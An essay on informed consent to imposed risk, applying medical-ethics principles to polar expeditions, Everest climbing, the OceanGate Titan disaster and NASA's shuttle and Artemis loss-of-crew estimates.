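# Informed consent and the risks that powerful technologies impose on the public

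## What consent to risk means

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely after learning and understanding the relevant facts. Surgeons need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they experiment on people. The idea also fits a passenger on an experimental spacecraft, who can ask about the accident record, question the engineers and decide not to fly. It fits people living beneath the flight path much less well, because debris could kill them if the craft breaks up and nobody asked whether they accept that risk. Risk imposition means creating or raising the chance that someone else comes to harm, as the operator does to these residents. The passenger and the residents are all risk-bearers, meaning people whom the danger could reach.

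With most powerful technologies, few of the people exposed to the risk have consented to it. This is true of a dam, a chemical works, or an AI system that a company releases to the public.

### Residual risk and unknown odds

No set of precautions removes every danger, and engineers call what remains residual risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary entry *residual risk* (2013) defines the term as the risk that remains after protective measures. It distinguishes the risk left after the designer has acted from the risk left after the user has acted too. A household under a flight path is neither designer nor user, but it lives with the risk that remains after both have acted.

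So someone has decided how much precaution is enough, perhaps without knowing everything that could go wrong. The IADC's *Residual Risk*, a drilling-industry glossary page that reproduces international risk-management definitions, notes that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". The European Union's AI Act also relies on the concept of residual risk. *Article 9*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires measures to ensure that the risk remaining in a high-risk AI system "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify whose judgement counts or require the agreement of the people whom the system might harm.

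Some numerical estimates of residual risk deserve more trust than others. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight proposed reserving the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Decision theorists similarly say that people decide under risk when they have the relevant probabilities, and under uncertainty when they have only some or none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates the difference with machine parts. If a part has a long service history, an engineer can treat its failure rate as known. For a new type of part, the engineer has only expert estimates, which need continual revision.

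Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that odds are almost never fully known outside textbook examples with fair dice and coins. People who treat the odds in a real decision as known have chosen to simplify it. An expert's exact figure does not settle the matter for anyone else, because experts make mistakes, and for a layperson the chance of such a mistake may be the larger part of the danger. Hansson gives the example of someone who has opened a revolver, found it empty, and says he knows it is unloaded. If another person then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he will refuse, and Hansson thinks this is reasonable. Likewise, an engineer may be right to use a risk estimate in planning even though a household has good reason to doubt it.

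### The elements of informed consent

Consent became a requirement of research ethics through a criminal trial. In 1947, a tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Nazi physicians of inhumane experiments on human beings, and the case produced ten principles for research on people, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have the legal capacity to consent and be able to choose without force, deceit or duress. The subject must also know and understand enough to reach "an understanding and enlightened decision", so the experimenter has to explain the experiment's purpose, length and method, and "all inconveniences and hazards reasonably to be expected". Whoever runs the experiment has a personal duty to make sure the consent meets these conditions, and cannot delegate it.

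Later writers sorted these demands into a list that hardly anyone disputes. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), gives the five elements of informed consent as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Competence determines whom one should ask at all. It also depends on the task, so the same patient may be competent to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not about a complicated, dangerous one.

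Faden and Beauchamp set out the list but don't use it as a definition. A physician who needs an operation can give informed consent without any disclosure, because she already knows the facts. On their account, authorisation matters most. A person gives informed consent when she substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free of other people's control, and intentionally authorises someone to carry it out. Going along with a plan is not enough. They compare it to a child submitting to a spanking from the school principal, which in no sense gives permission for it. A person who authorises something lends her authority to whoever will do it and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows.

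Institutions need a standard they can check, so a second, more bureaucratic sense of "informed consent" has developed alongside this one, in which any consent counts if it satisfies the rules in force. Consent can meet either sense without meeting the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a well-informed nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her injured twin in a state where people cannot consent to surgery until they are twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. They also describe a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid so long as a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not. Similarly, a spacecraft passenger's signature could satisfy every regulation while authorising very little.

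According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, many participants in medical trials fail to take in statistical information about risk, and they tend to overrate the benefits of taking part. Some philosophers hold that people who don't understand what they are consenting to have not authorised it, so their consent cannot justify the trial. Others reply that researchers have done their part once they have offered a fair opportunity to understand. The second view is easier to accept, but it more clearly protects researchers from blame than volunteers from harm.

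Applying any of this to spacecraft or power stations needs justification. Faden and Beauchamp confined the term "informed consent" to medicine and research. They granted that it could be stretched to cover any autonomous authorisation, but denied that any significant document on the subject had used it that way. Nor does anybody demand individual consent for everything that affects health. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consent points out, governments change traffic rules, with large effects on accident rates, without asking each citizen. The medical model is still the most fully developed account of what it takes for a person to accept a risk, so it is a useful standard even where nobody could meet it in full.

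### What consent changes

By default, people have claims against one another, such as a claim that a stranger not cut them open or lock them in a capsule. Consent waives such a claim, but only for a particular act under a particular description. If a man lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination, the same touch for another purpose would still wrong him.

A waiver also applies only to the person who gives it. The passenger can waive her own claim not to have an operator endanger her life, but not her neighbour's. Even in medicine, this limit is hard to keep to. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) describes a young person who takes a test for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. A positive result shows that a parent who has no symptoms yet, and who did not consent to the test, will also develop the disease.

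People can normally withdraw consent. If a patient changes her mind before an invasive procedure, performing it becomes impermissible, whereas a seller who has signed away a car cannot reclaim it by changing her mind. *The Nuremberg Code* likewise lets subjects end an experiment when they can no longer bear to continue. Some philosophers think that nobody can sign away this right to leave. In practice, withdrawal may become physically impossible, as it does for a rocket passenger once the ascent begins. A technology that has spread through a whole society may give people no point at which they can withdraw.

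Some limits on risk apply even when the subject consents. The Nuremberg Code forbids experiments when there is prior reason to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," where the experimenting physicians also serve as subjects. It also limits the risk to what the problem's humanitarian importance justifies.

### Knowledge, tolerance, benefit and silence

Consenting to a risk takes more than knowing about it. People arguing about public risk often mistake some other attitude for consent, most commonly knowledge. A householder who studies the operator's map of possible debris may understand the danger better than the passenger does without having given anyone permission to impose it. The legal defence of assumption of risk requires that a person both knew of the risk and accepted it voluntarily.

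Tolerance is harder to tell apart from consent, because the two can look the same from outside. A tenant who stays beside a new refinery because she can afford nothing else puts up with the fumes, much as the child in Faden and Beauchamp's comparison puts up with the spanking. Her choice to stay may not be voluntary, even though she could have left. One test of voluntariness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports from the philosophers Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, is whether the proposal itself unfairly reduced the person's options. A sick and poor patient who joins a risky trial to obtain a drug loses no options because of the offer, whereas the refinery took away the tenant's option to live in the same place and breathe clean air.

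People do not consent to something just by benefiting from it, however large the benefit. If doctors force a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness who has refused one on religious grounds, they may save the patient's life, but they have still acted without consent. Similarly, a family that gets cheap electricity from a dam upstream has not thereby agreed to the risk of a flood. The benefit may help to show that the dam is fair to them, but that is a separate argument that needs its own defence.

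Silence sometimes expresses consent. A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and holds out an arm has agreed by a convention they both understand. Philosophers call this tacit consent. Without such a convention, silence is weak evidence of consent. Someone who carries no card refusing organ donation may never have thought about it. O'Neill lists other reasons people fail to object, including idleness, cynicism and fear of the consequences of dissent. She warns that if silence were enough, people would be consenting to everything they did not actively oppose.

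### Consenting to a danger of unknown size

Informed consent is harder to obtain when nobody can say how large the risk is. This is often the case with a new technology, and the size of the risk may still be unknown after the harm is done. Hansson imagines 1,000 people whose contact with a chemical raises their rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent. Five more of them fall ill, but no statistician could distinguish the increase from chance. As a rule of thumb, he writes, studies of human populations reliably detect only relative increases of about 10 per cent or more. For a common fatal disease, an extra lifetime risk of one in a hundred can therefore go unnoticed, in which case observation alone gives nobody a figure to disclose.

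Bioethicists generally hold that informed consent does not require knowing the odds, since otherwise no one could volunteer for the first trial of a drug. In their view, a researcher invalidates consent by hiding a known side effect, but not by being unaware of side effects because the science is young. The volunteer can then accept the uncertainty itself, provided that someone discloses it. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, a December 2025 paper on drug safety, treats clear communication of uncertainties, alongside risks, as a core obligation of informed consent. Some philosophers extend the point to the volunteer's own understanding, and hold that a person can validly agree to something she grasps poorly if she knows this and prefers to go ahead.

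On this view, disclosure must include how uncertain the risk estimate is. Suppose engineers tell a passenger that her chance of death is one in a hundred, when that figure is a guess that could be far too high or far too low. She has then accepted a danger that they misdescribed, and a vaguer estimate would have given her better grounds for deciding.

O'Neill raises a more basic doubt about what any consent can cover. She argues that people always consent to a particular proposition, and that their consent does not automatically extend to closely related propositions or to the consequences of what they agreed to. A patient may accept a genetic test without having accepted the bad news it brings. People therefore fully consent to very little, and "rather little can be legitimated by appeal to consent". O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, calls complete and wholly specific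 consent "an illusion".

The argument limits consent to uncertain risks but doesn't rule it out. A volunteer who takes a drug with unknown side effects agrees to an unmeasured chance of harms such as liver failure, though not to the liver failure itself. That is enough to answer the complaint that the researchers exposed her without permission, because the rest of what she agreed to is narrow. She takes one drug, at a stated dose, in a trial that she can leave. The agreement has less content as its description gets broader. Someone who gave permission for "whatever this technology may do" would nominally have agreed to every outcome but weighed almost none of them.

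O'Neill argues that longer disclosure forms will not close the gap, because they soon exceed what anyone has the time or training to absorb, and consent obtained by overwhelming people justifies nothing. In her 2003 paper, she gives consent procedures the more modest aim of limiting deception and coercion, and says people should be able to control how much information they receive and rescind what they have agreed to. In her earlier article, she suggests two stages of consent for systems too complex for individuals to judge. The public would first consent to the system as a whole, and individuals would then consent to particular acts within it, with simple ways to check that those in charge had kept to the terms. An Icelandic project that linked health, genetic and family records used a procedure of this sort, and critics objected to how its organisers conducted the public stage.

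## How expedition members accepted dangers nobody could measure

For most of the history of exploration, nobody could tell a volunteer the odds of coming home. The British naval officer Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, and he and his four companions died on the way back. In his *Message to the Public* (1912), written in the tent where he died, Scott said "We took risks, we knew we took them" and concluded that the party therefore had "no cause for complaint".

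Scott also uses the message to defend his planning. He denies that faulty organisation caused the disaster and blames the loss of ponies, bad weather, soft snow, a fuel shortage he could not explain, and a final storm that trapped the party 11 miles from a supply depot. He insists that nobody in the world would have expected the temperatures they met, which fell to about −47°F at night. So he maintains both that the men knew they were taking risks and that they could not have foreseen what killed them. Both claims can be true if the men accepted a chance of dying that nobody had measured, much as the first volunteers for a new drug do. But how informed their agreement was depends on what they knew about the plan, which Scott's word alone cannot establish.

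Some better evidence comes from Apsley Cherry-Garrard, another member of the expedition, who recalled a conversation with Henry Bowers, one of the men who died in the tent with Scott. In his memoir, republished by Standard Ebooks, Cherry-Garrard writes that the plan allowed seven days' food for the descent between two depots on a glacier, and that Bowers thought this was "running it fine". So at least one of the dead knew how narrow the margin was before he set out. The men had also spent most of a year in Antarctica before the polar journey and had seen how the ponies and sledges performed.

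### What polar crews could refuse

An expedition's leader and backers chose the ship and route and arranged the funding before most members joined. The sailors then signed ship's articles, a contract that set out the voyage, their wages and their duty to obey the master's lawful orders. It included no estimate of their chances of survival.

Antarctic expeditions were hard to leave. In 1915, ice crushed the *Endurance*, the ship of Ernest Shackleton's 1914–17 expedition. The carpenter, Harry McNish, later refused to go on hauling boats across the floes, arguing that the ship's articles, the contract the crew had signed, had lapsed with the loss of the ship. Shackleton read the articles aloud and insisted that they still applied, and McNish gave way. Even if Shackleton had released him, he had nowhere else to go. Robert Falcon Scott's men could leave only when the supply ship called, and several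 went home on it in early 1912.

The decision to join therefore mattered most, and some members plainly made it freely. Cherry-Garrard and the army officer Lawrence Oates each contributed £1,000 to Scott's expedition and could have stayed comfortably in England. Edgar Evans, the first of the polar party to die, was a naval petty officer serving under a naval captain, so it is harder to know how free he felt.

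None of these men could consent on behalf of their families. Scott ended his message by appealing to the country to look after "those who depend on us", and in a letter he asked an admiral to secure an income for his widow and son. He treated death as a risk the party's members had accepted, but he knew that their families would also suffer the consequences.

### Shackleton's advertisement

People often cite a newspaper advertisement that Shackleton supposedly placed for one of his expeditions as an example of frank recruitment. In the version from Ohio State University Libraries (2016), he sought men for a "hazardous journey", warned of small wages and bitter cold, called their safe return "doubtful", and offered honour and recognition if they succeeded.

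Shackleton probably never placed the famous advertisement seeking men for his expedition. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Shackleton Probably Never Took Out an Ad Seeking Men*, a $100 reward for a copy of the original had gone unclaimed for at least 12 years. O'Toole (2014), in *Famous Ernest Shackleton advertisement in 1944*, traced the text to a 1944 book by Carl Elmore, who gave no source. The book appeared five years before the version that quotation dictionaries cite. Discerning History's *Men Wanted*, a blog post, adds that a search of *The Times*, where the advertisement supposedly ran, finds nothing, and that Elmore's text has the American spelling "honor", while Shackleton wrote "honour" in his books.

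Even a genuine advertisement like this would have disclosed little. It names death as a possible outcome, but a volunteer would also need to know about the ship, the supplies and the leader's debts. The debts may have mattered a good deal. The Independent's *Explorer Ernest Shackleton 'put media before his men'* reports evidence that he turned down a sturdier ship to protect a lucrative newspaper deal, and that this may have endangered some of his men. A volunteer could have accepted every hardship in the advertisement without agreeing to be put at risk for a newspaper deal.

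### Everest, where the odds are known

Climbers on Mount Everest can look up a death rate. Huey, Carroll and colleagues (2020) calculated it in *Mountaineers on Mount Everest* from the Himalayan Database, an archive of interviews with expeditions. They counted only the 5,324 climbers who were listed on a climbing permit and making their first attempt, in spring, by the standard commercial routes. Of those who climbed between 1990 and 2005, 1.6 per cent died, compared with 1.0 per cent between 2006 and 2019, a fall that was only just statistically significant. The chance of reaching the summit roughly doubled over the same period, to about two in three.

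An average like this can mislead people who rely on it. In the later period, 4.1 per cent of climbers aged 60 or over died, compared with 0.9 per cent of younger ones. Among those who reached the summit, 10.5 per cent of the older group died on the way down, compared with 1.1 per cent of the rest. If an operator tells a 65-year-old that one climber in a hundred dies, the figure is true, but her own risk is about four times as high. The study also leaves out 2014 and 2015, when an avalanche and then an earthquake closed the mountain. Its rates therefore describe seasons without a major disaster, but climbers cannot know when they book whether theirs will be one of them. In 2023, after the study's period ended, at least 17 people died on Everest, including hired workers.

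In 2025 Nepal raised the fee for a spring Everest permit from $11,000 to $15,000 and began requiring at least one guide for every two climbers on peaks above 8,000 metres. The government also proposed restricting Everest permits to people who had already climbed a 7,000-metre peak in Nepal. The evidence that this restriction would save lives is weak. Huey and colleagues found no link between earlier climbing in Nepal and the risk of death, although their data didn't include climbs in the Andes or Alaska. They also found that about 70 per cent of the people who received permits from Nepal between 2015 and 2019 had never reached the top of a Nepalese peak.

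A rule requiring guides protects clients partly by sending more hired workers up the mountain. Many of these workers are Sherpas, an ethnic group from the Everest region. They fix the ropes and carry food, tents and oxygen to the high camps. To do this on the Nepalese side, they cross the Khumbu Icefall, an unstable stretch of glacier, far more often than the clients do. In April 2014 an avalanche there killed 16 of the workers.

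The workers' consent was better informed than their clients', because few people know the icefall as well as the workers do. It is harder to judge whether their consent was voluntary. By Miller and Wertheimer's test, the workers choose freely because the job offer takes no option away from them. That seems right about the decision to take the job, but less convincing about a particular morning in the icefall, when a worker who thinks the ice looks bad has to weigh one more trip against his wages and his chance of work next year.

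After the avalanche many Sherpas refused to go on, and the season on the Nepalese side ended. They were able to withdraw, but it took 16 deaths and a joint refusal. They were also angry that the government had first offered each bereaved family only about $400. A worker can accept a danger and still have a fair complaint about what his employer or the state pays his family if he is killed.

The published odds do not apply to these workers either. Huey and colleagues excluded them because many were not trying for the summit, their ages were sometimes unknown, and the records for some expeditions in Tibet were incomplete. The study gives clients an estimate of their own risk but leaves out the workers who probably help keep that risk low.

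### The *Titan* passengers

The American company OceanGate built the submersible *Titan* to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down in the North Atlantic. On 18 June 2023 its carbon-fibre hull imploded during a dive, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, OceanGate's chief executive Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the disaster preventable and identifies OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering protocols as the primary cause.

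Customers who signed OceanGate Expeditions' *Waiver and Release of Liability Agreement* (2023), a four-page form, acknowledged that no regulatory body had approved or certified the "experimental" vessel and that its builders had used materials uncommon in crewed submersibles. They also acknowledged that a failure could kill them and that the form's list of dangers was incomplete, and they assumed all risks, "both known and unknown". They could decline any dive. They released the company from claims over its own negligence, but soon after the implosion, legal experts said in a report carried by Fortune (2023) that much in any court case would depend on what investigators discovered.

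OceanGate called these customers "mission specialists", a term it borrowed from spaceflight. The U.S. Coast Guard traced the label to vessel inspection rules. A submersible that carries even one paying passenger in U.S. waters has to meet the rules for small passenger vessels, while one that carries scientists can qualify as a research vessel with very little oversight. OceanGate first called its customers "citizen scientists", and its co-founder suggested to investigators that the later name was an attempt to get around the passenger rules. By 2022 a place cost $250,000, and many who paid did little or no scientific work.

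The label also changed how the arrangement looked. Rush compared the company's funding to that of early twentieth-century exploration, when wealthy individuals paid for expeditions, and Oates had paid to go with Scott. But Oates lived with the expedition's equipment for months before his life depended on it. OceanGate's customers had far less opportunity to judge the submersible, and the company withheld important facts about it.

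In 2019 OceanGate's staff found a large crack in *Titan*'s first hull. The company cancelled that summer's expedition and told its customers that the operator of the support ship had withdrawn, without mentioning the crack. It then built a second hull, which later imploded. During the 2022 expedition, the people on one dive in the second hull heard a loud bang as they neared the surface. OceanGate said the hull had shifted in its frame. According to the investigators, layers of the carbon fibre had separated, and the company's own sensors showed the hull straining differently from then on. The logs recorded 120 acoustic events per sensor that season, after none in 2021. Rush had repeatedly said that the monitoring system would give ample warning if a hull that had gone quiet began to make noises again.

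OceanGate then left *Titan* uncovered in a Canadian dockyard from July until February, through repeated freezing and thawing. The company had received a quotation of 1,750 Canadian dollars for a protective cover but did not accept it. The 2023 waiver mentions none of this. NTSB (2025), the report of a separate US National Transportation Safety Board inquiry, also criticises OceanGate's analysis of the sensor data.

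One of the few numbers in the waiver was misleading. OceanGate wrote that the vessel had made "fewer than 90 dives", 13 of them to the depth of the *Titanic*. The 13 matches the U.S. Coast Guard's count for the second hull, but the company's total included 49 dives by the first hull, which OceanGate had scrapped. The hull that customers boarded in 2023 had made fewer than 40. Before it first carried customers to the wreck, it had made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres.

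The timing of the waiver made it harder to refuse. OceanGate emailed a draft in advance, but discussed it in detail and collected signatures only after customers had paid and travelled to the port, with no guarantee of a refund. The investigators concluded that the company did this deliberately to pressure people to sign. Customers also faced pressure during a dive in 2021, when equipment failed near the seabed. Rush was reluctant to drop a weight tray because he had no spare and would have had to end the season's dives. The mission director, who was on the surface ship, testified that a crew member told him Rush had asked each person aboard to agree to stay down for 24 hours, saying the company would otherwise go out of business, and that only a co-pilot had refused. The others may have agreed, but consent is unreliable when a pilot asks for it in a sealed vessel 3,800 metres down.

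Signing a document that mentioned death did not make the customers' consent informed. They knew they could die but not how much reason there was to expect it, which they needed to know to decide. OceanGate could have told them that a previous crew had heard a bang, that nobody had removed the inner lining afterwards to look for cracks, and that more than half the advertised dives belonged to a different hull. Its defenders might say that it could not disclose what it had failed to understand, and the investigators did find that it lacked the expertise to interpret its own data, but disclosing these facts took no expertise.

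### Shared danger and accepted ignorance

Rush dived in the hull he had commissioned, just as Scott marched on the rations he had planned. A leader who shares the danger has good reason to look for faults, and the others can see that he believes what he tells them. The Nuremberg Code makes a similar allowance for physicians who serve as their own subjects. Sharing the danger is valuable, but the *Titan* case shows how little it guarantees. Rush's willingness to pilot the submersible was evidence of his confidence, which was misplaced. He also left the post of engineering director empty for the 2023 season. An earlier director had refused to approve the first hull and lost his job.

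Bowers was better placed than a *Titan* customer because he could check Scott's judgement against the food allowance. The customer could not see the carbon fibre behind the submersible's lining or read the strain records. The freedom to stay at home matters most when people can check such evidence before they commit themselves. Oates could have withdrawn in England and lost little, but a Sherpa who stays at home loses a season's wages, and a *Titan* customer who changed his mind at the dock risked losing $250,000.

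Many adventurers would object that this asks too much. People go to unexplored places partly because nobody knows what will happen there, and a rule that let them accept only measured dangers would have kept everyone away from the Pole. Some of OceanGate's customers clearly had an appetite for risk. On the dive that ended with the bang, *Titan* briefly became entangled in the wreck, and one customer then persuaded the pilot to carry on while others aboard wanted to surface. If a competent adult says she doesn't know the odds, doesn't expect anyone to find them out and wants to go anyway, it is hard to see what right anyone has to overrule her.

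This is a good reply when the organiser shares the volunteer's ignorance or the volunteer has chosen it, and it justifies a great deal of exploration. Suppose one party crosses an unmapped glacier, while another crosses a glacier whose crevasses are marked on a map in the leader's pocket. Both parties may have signed up for the unknown, but the second has accepted a danger that its leader could have described. A volunteer may ask not to be shown the map, but at least two of OceanGate's customers made no such choice. Six days before the implosion, ocean swells repeatedly slammed *Titan* against its launch platform with a married couple aboard. The couple testified to the U.S. Coast Guard that they asked Rush afterwards whether the hull could have fractured, and he replied that it was basically "indestructible".

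A willing adventurer accepts unknown dangers only for herself. During the same accident, divers had to work beside the heaving submersible to strap it down, and one customer inside thought the divers were in far more danger than the people aboard.

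## What astronauts were told about their odds

NASA can give its astronauts a calculated chance that the mission will kill them, known as the loss-of-crew probability, which no polar volunteer had. Before the Space Shuttle first flew, in 1981, estimates ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. Decades later, analysts who knew what had since gone wrong put the risk of that flight at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 12. By the later estimates, the two astronauts aboard had accepted a risk at least forty times as great as the official figures suggested. Like Scott's men in Antarctica, they knew they might die but had no reliable figure for how likely it was.

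### From valves to a probability

NASA uses probabilistic risk assessment to examine what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow, according to *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, an agency presentation. One of the method's main tools is the fault tree, which Boeing and Bell Labs developed around 1960 to study launch systems for nuclear weapons, according to NASA analyst Boyer (2018).

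An analyst puts the loss of the crew at the top of a fault tree and asks which failures could cause it, then which smaller failures could cause those, down to single valves, seals and computers. The analyst estimates each part's failure rate from tests, service records or expert opinion, then works back up the tree to combine them. If any one of several failures would be enough, their chances roughly add, so if two boosters each fail once in 100 flights, the chance of losing at least one is about 1 in 50. The chances multiply when several parts must fail together, provided the failures are independent.

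Failures are often not independent. Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had two rubber O-rings to hold back hot gas. Suppose, for illustration, that each ring fails on one flight in 100. If the failures are independent, both rings fail on one flight in 10,000. But cold weather stiffens both rings at once. If one ring failure in ten has a shared cause like this, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 1,000.

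A new vehicle makes the calculation even harder because the failure rates for its untried parts are partly guesses. The tree also includes only the failures that people have thought of, so any failure left out is treated as having zero probability. The Journal of Space Commerce reported that NASA's independent safety panel objected in February 2026 to the existing plan for Artemis III, which was then meant to return astronauts to the lunar surface. The panel considered the risk unacceptable because the plan involved too many firsts.

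### The estimates and the record

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) of NASA's Johnson Space Center measured how much risk the early shuttle estimates had missed. Hamlin recalculated the risk of earlier missions using a model that NASA had refined over 30 years of flights. The result for the first flight was 1 in 12, according to Orr (2015), who cites the study in an analysis of the shuttle's software errors.

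Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and then dropped in steps, after accidents had shown where the worst dangers lay. Engineers might have expected a steadier decline as they learned from each flight. The risk sometimes rose, for instance when NASA reduced safety margins to improve performance. NASA was lucky not to lose a shuttle before *Challenger*, on the 25th flight. If the risk stayed at 1 in 12 until then, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was only about 12 per cent.

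An earlier NASA estimate, by contrast, seems to have been too pessimistic. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (2021) that an assessment during the Apollo Moon programme put the chance of success below 5 per cent, and that NASA's administrator stopped such work because "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) also describe the early results as very pessimistic. But NASA's guide to risk assessment introduces the story with "Legend has it", so some details may have been exaggerated. If the figure applied to a single landing mission, it was far too low. Apollo crews landed on six of their seven attempts, which would happen in about one in ten million such programmes if each attempt had a 1 in 20 chance of success.

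Jones, a NASA researcher, blames the shuttle's dangerous design on the administrator's decision, because afterwards nobody had to consider the estimated risk. The argument is plausible even though the estimate was wrong. An inaccurate estimate can still lead engineers to look for the factors behind it, and an agency that hides the estimate loses that benefit and the chance to tell its crews.

After the shuttle retired, NASA paid two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station and required a loss-of-crew probability no worse than 1 in 270. The calculated figure was 1 in 276 for SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, and 1 in 295 for Boeing's Starliner, which made Starliner look slightly safer. On Starliner's first crewed flight, in June 2024, helium leaked from the propulsion system and several thrusters failed as it approached the station. Engineers had thought they understood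 the thrusters when the 1 in 295 figure was calculated, but now they could not predict with enough confidence how the thrusters would behave on the way home. NASA's managers decided to bring the capsule back empty. It landed safely, and its two astronauts returned in a Crew Dragon the following March.

For the first two Artemis landings, the highest chance of losing the crew that NASA will accept is about 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole trip, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*, which reports on a March 2026 review. These figures are limits, not predictions.

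| Mission | Chance of losing the crew | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | 1 in 10 | Comparison figure given by Spaceflight Now |
| Shuttle, first flight | 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 | Estimates before launch |
| Shuttle, first flight | 1 in 10 to 1 in 12 | Estimates in hindsight |
| Shuttle, all 135 flights | 1 in 68 | Two crews lost |
| Crew Dragon | 1 in 276 | Calculated estimate |
| Starliner | 1 in 295 | Calculated estimate |
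| Artemis, first two landings | 1 in 30 | Threshold for the whole trip |

NASA has to show largely by calculation that a lander meets its risk threshold, so the real danger could be greater. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that the uncrewed test landings need not include life-support systems or airlocks. SpaceX's lander can also fly its test without the elevator that astronauts will use to descend 115 feet to the surface. If the elevator jams on a crewed mission, they will have no other way back into the cabin. *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, the NASA Office of Inspector General's summary of its review, adds that NASA could not rescue a stranded crew.

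### How little a safe flight proves

Crewed spacecraft fly too seldom for analysts to learn much about the risk by counting flights, so they still need a fault tree.

Suppose someone knows nothing about a new rocket and treats every failure rate between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *n* flights without a loss, the weight on each possible failure rate *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average of *p* under those weights is 1/(*n* + 2). The predicted chance that the next flight fails is therefore 1 in 3 after one success, and 1 in 26 after the shuttle's first 24. Engineers would call these estimates too high, since they know a good deal about a rocket before it flies. They may be right, but then their confidence comes from the engineering, and a single successful flight adds little to it.

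Showing by flights alone, at 95 per cent confidence, that a capsule met NASA's requirement of no more than a 1 in 270 risk of losing the crew would take about 808 flights without such a loss. If the true risk is 1 in 270, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a loss is (269/270)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches 808. At the shuttle's average pace, that many flights would take about 180 years. Even the much looser Artemis threshold of 1 in 30 would take 89 flights.

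Even after 135 flights, the shuttle's own record gives only a rough estimate of its risk. Two losses are consistent, at the same level of confidence, with any constant risk from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 550 per flight. Hamlin also found that the risk was not constant, so the average of 1 in 68 does not describe the danger that any particular crew faced.

### What the *Challenger* and *Columbia* crews did not know

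*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, including the schoolteacher Christa McAuliffe. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

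The record of earlier rockets suggested a higher risk. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that boosted the shuttle, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that just under 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials disregarded such figures because the shuttle carried people, which they said made its probability of success "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

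The manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of a shuttle main engine failing at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre estimated it at 1 in 300, and the managers above them at 1 in 100,000. Feynman's reasoning was rougher and more candid. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more unexpected failure. Since a mission used about 500 seconds, that meant a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This estimate put a number on unknown failures, which a fault tree does not do by itself, but it left out the faults that engineers already knew about and had not fixed.

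Managers had also treated survival as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. Because a ring in a test had failed only when cut one radius deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The design has failed even though the bridge is still standing. A run of 24 safe flights has a 79 per cent chance if the risk is 1 in 100 and is almost certain if the risk is 1 in 100,000, so managers had hardly any reason to prefer their own figure to the engineers' on the basis of such a run.

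On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but managers overruled them. McAuliffe and the rest of the crew knew that spaceflight was dangerous. Feynman thought that McAuliffe was closer to knowing the true risk than NASA's managers would have people believe, and one of his chief complaints was that their figures had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were an airliner. But nobody told the crew about the dispute over that morning's launch, so the only people who could have refused to board could not take the engineers' warning into account.

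The crew of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, knew a little more. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. A week into the flight, a flight director emailed the commander and pilot about the strike and assured them that it was no concern for re-entry. He did not mention that engineers had asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, or that managers had not pursued the request. The crew could no longer withdraw from the mission by then, but better information might still have mattered. Investigators later judged that another shuttle might have been able to rescue them if NASA had recognised the damage early.

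On the day of the accident, President George W. Bush said that "these astronauts knew the dangers". Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* took up this remark in arguing that a country that values its astronauts must ask what it is gambling their lives on. Bush's remark was true of spaceflight in general, but the astronauts did not know about the hole in the wing.

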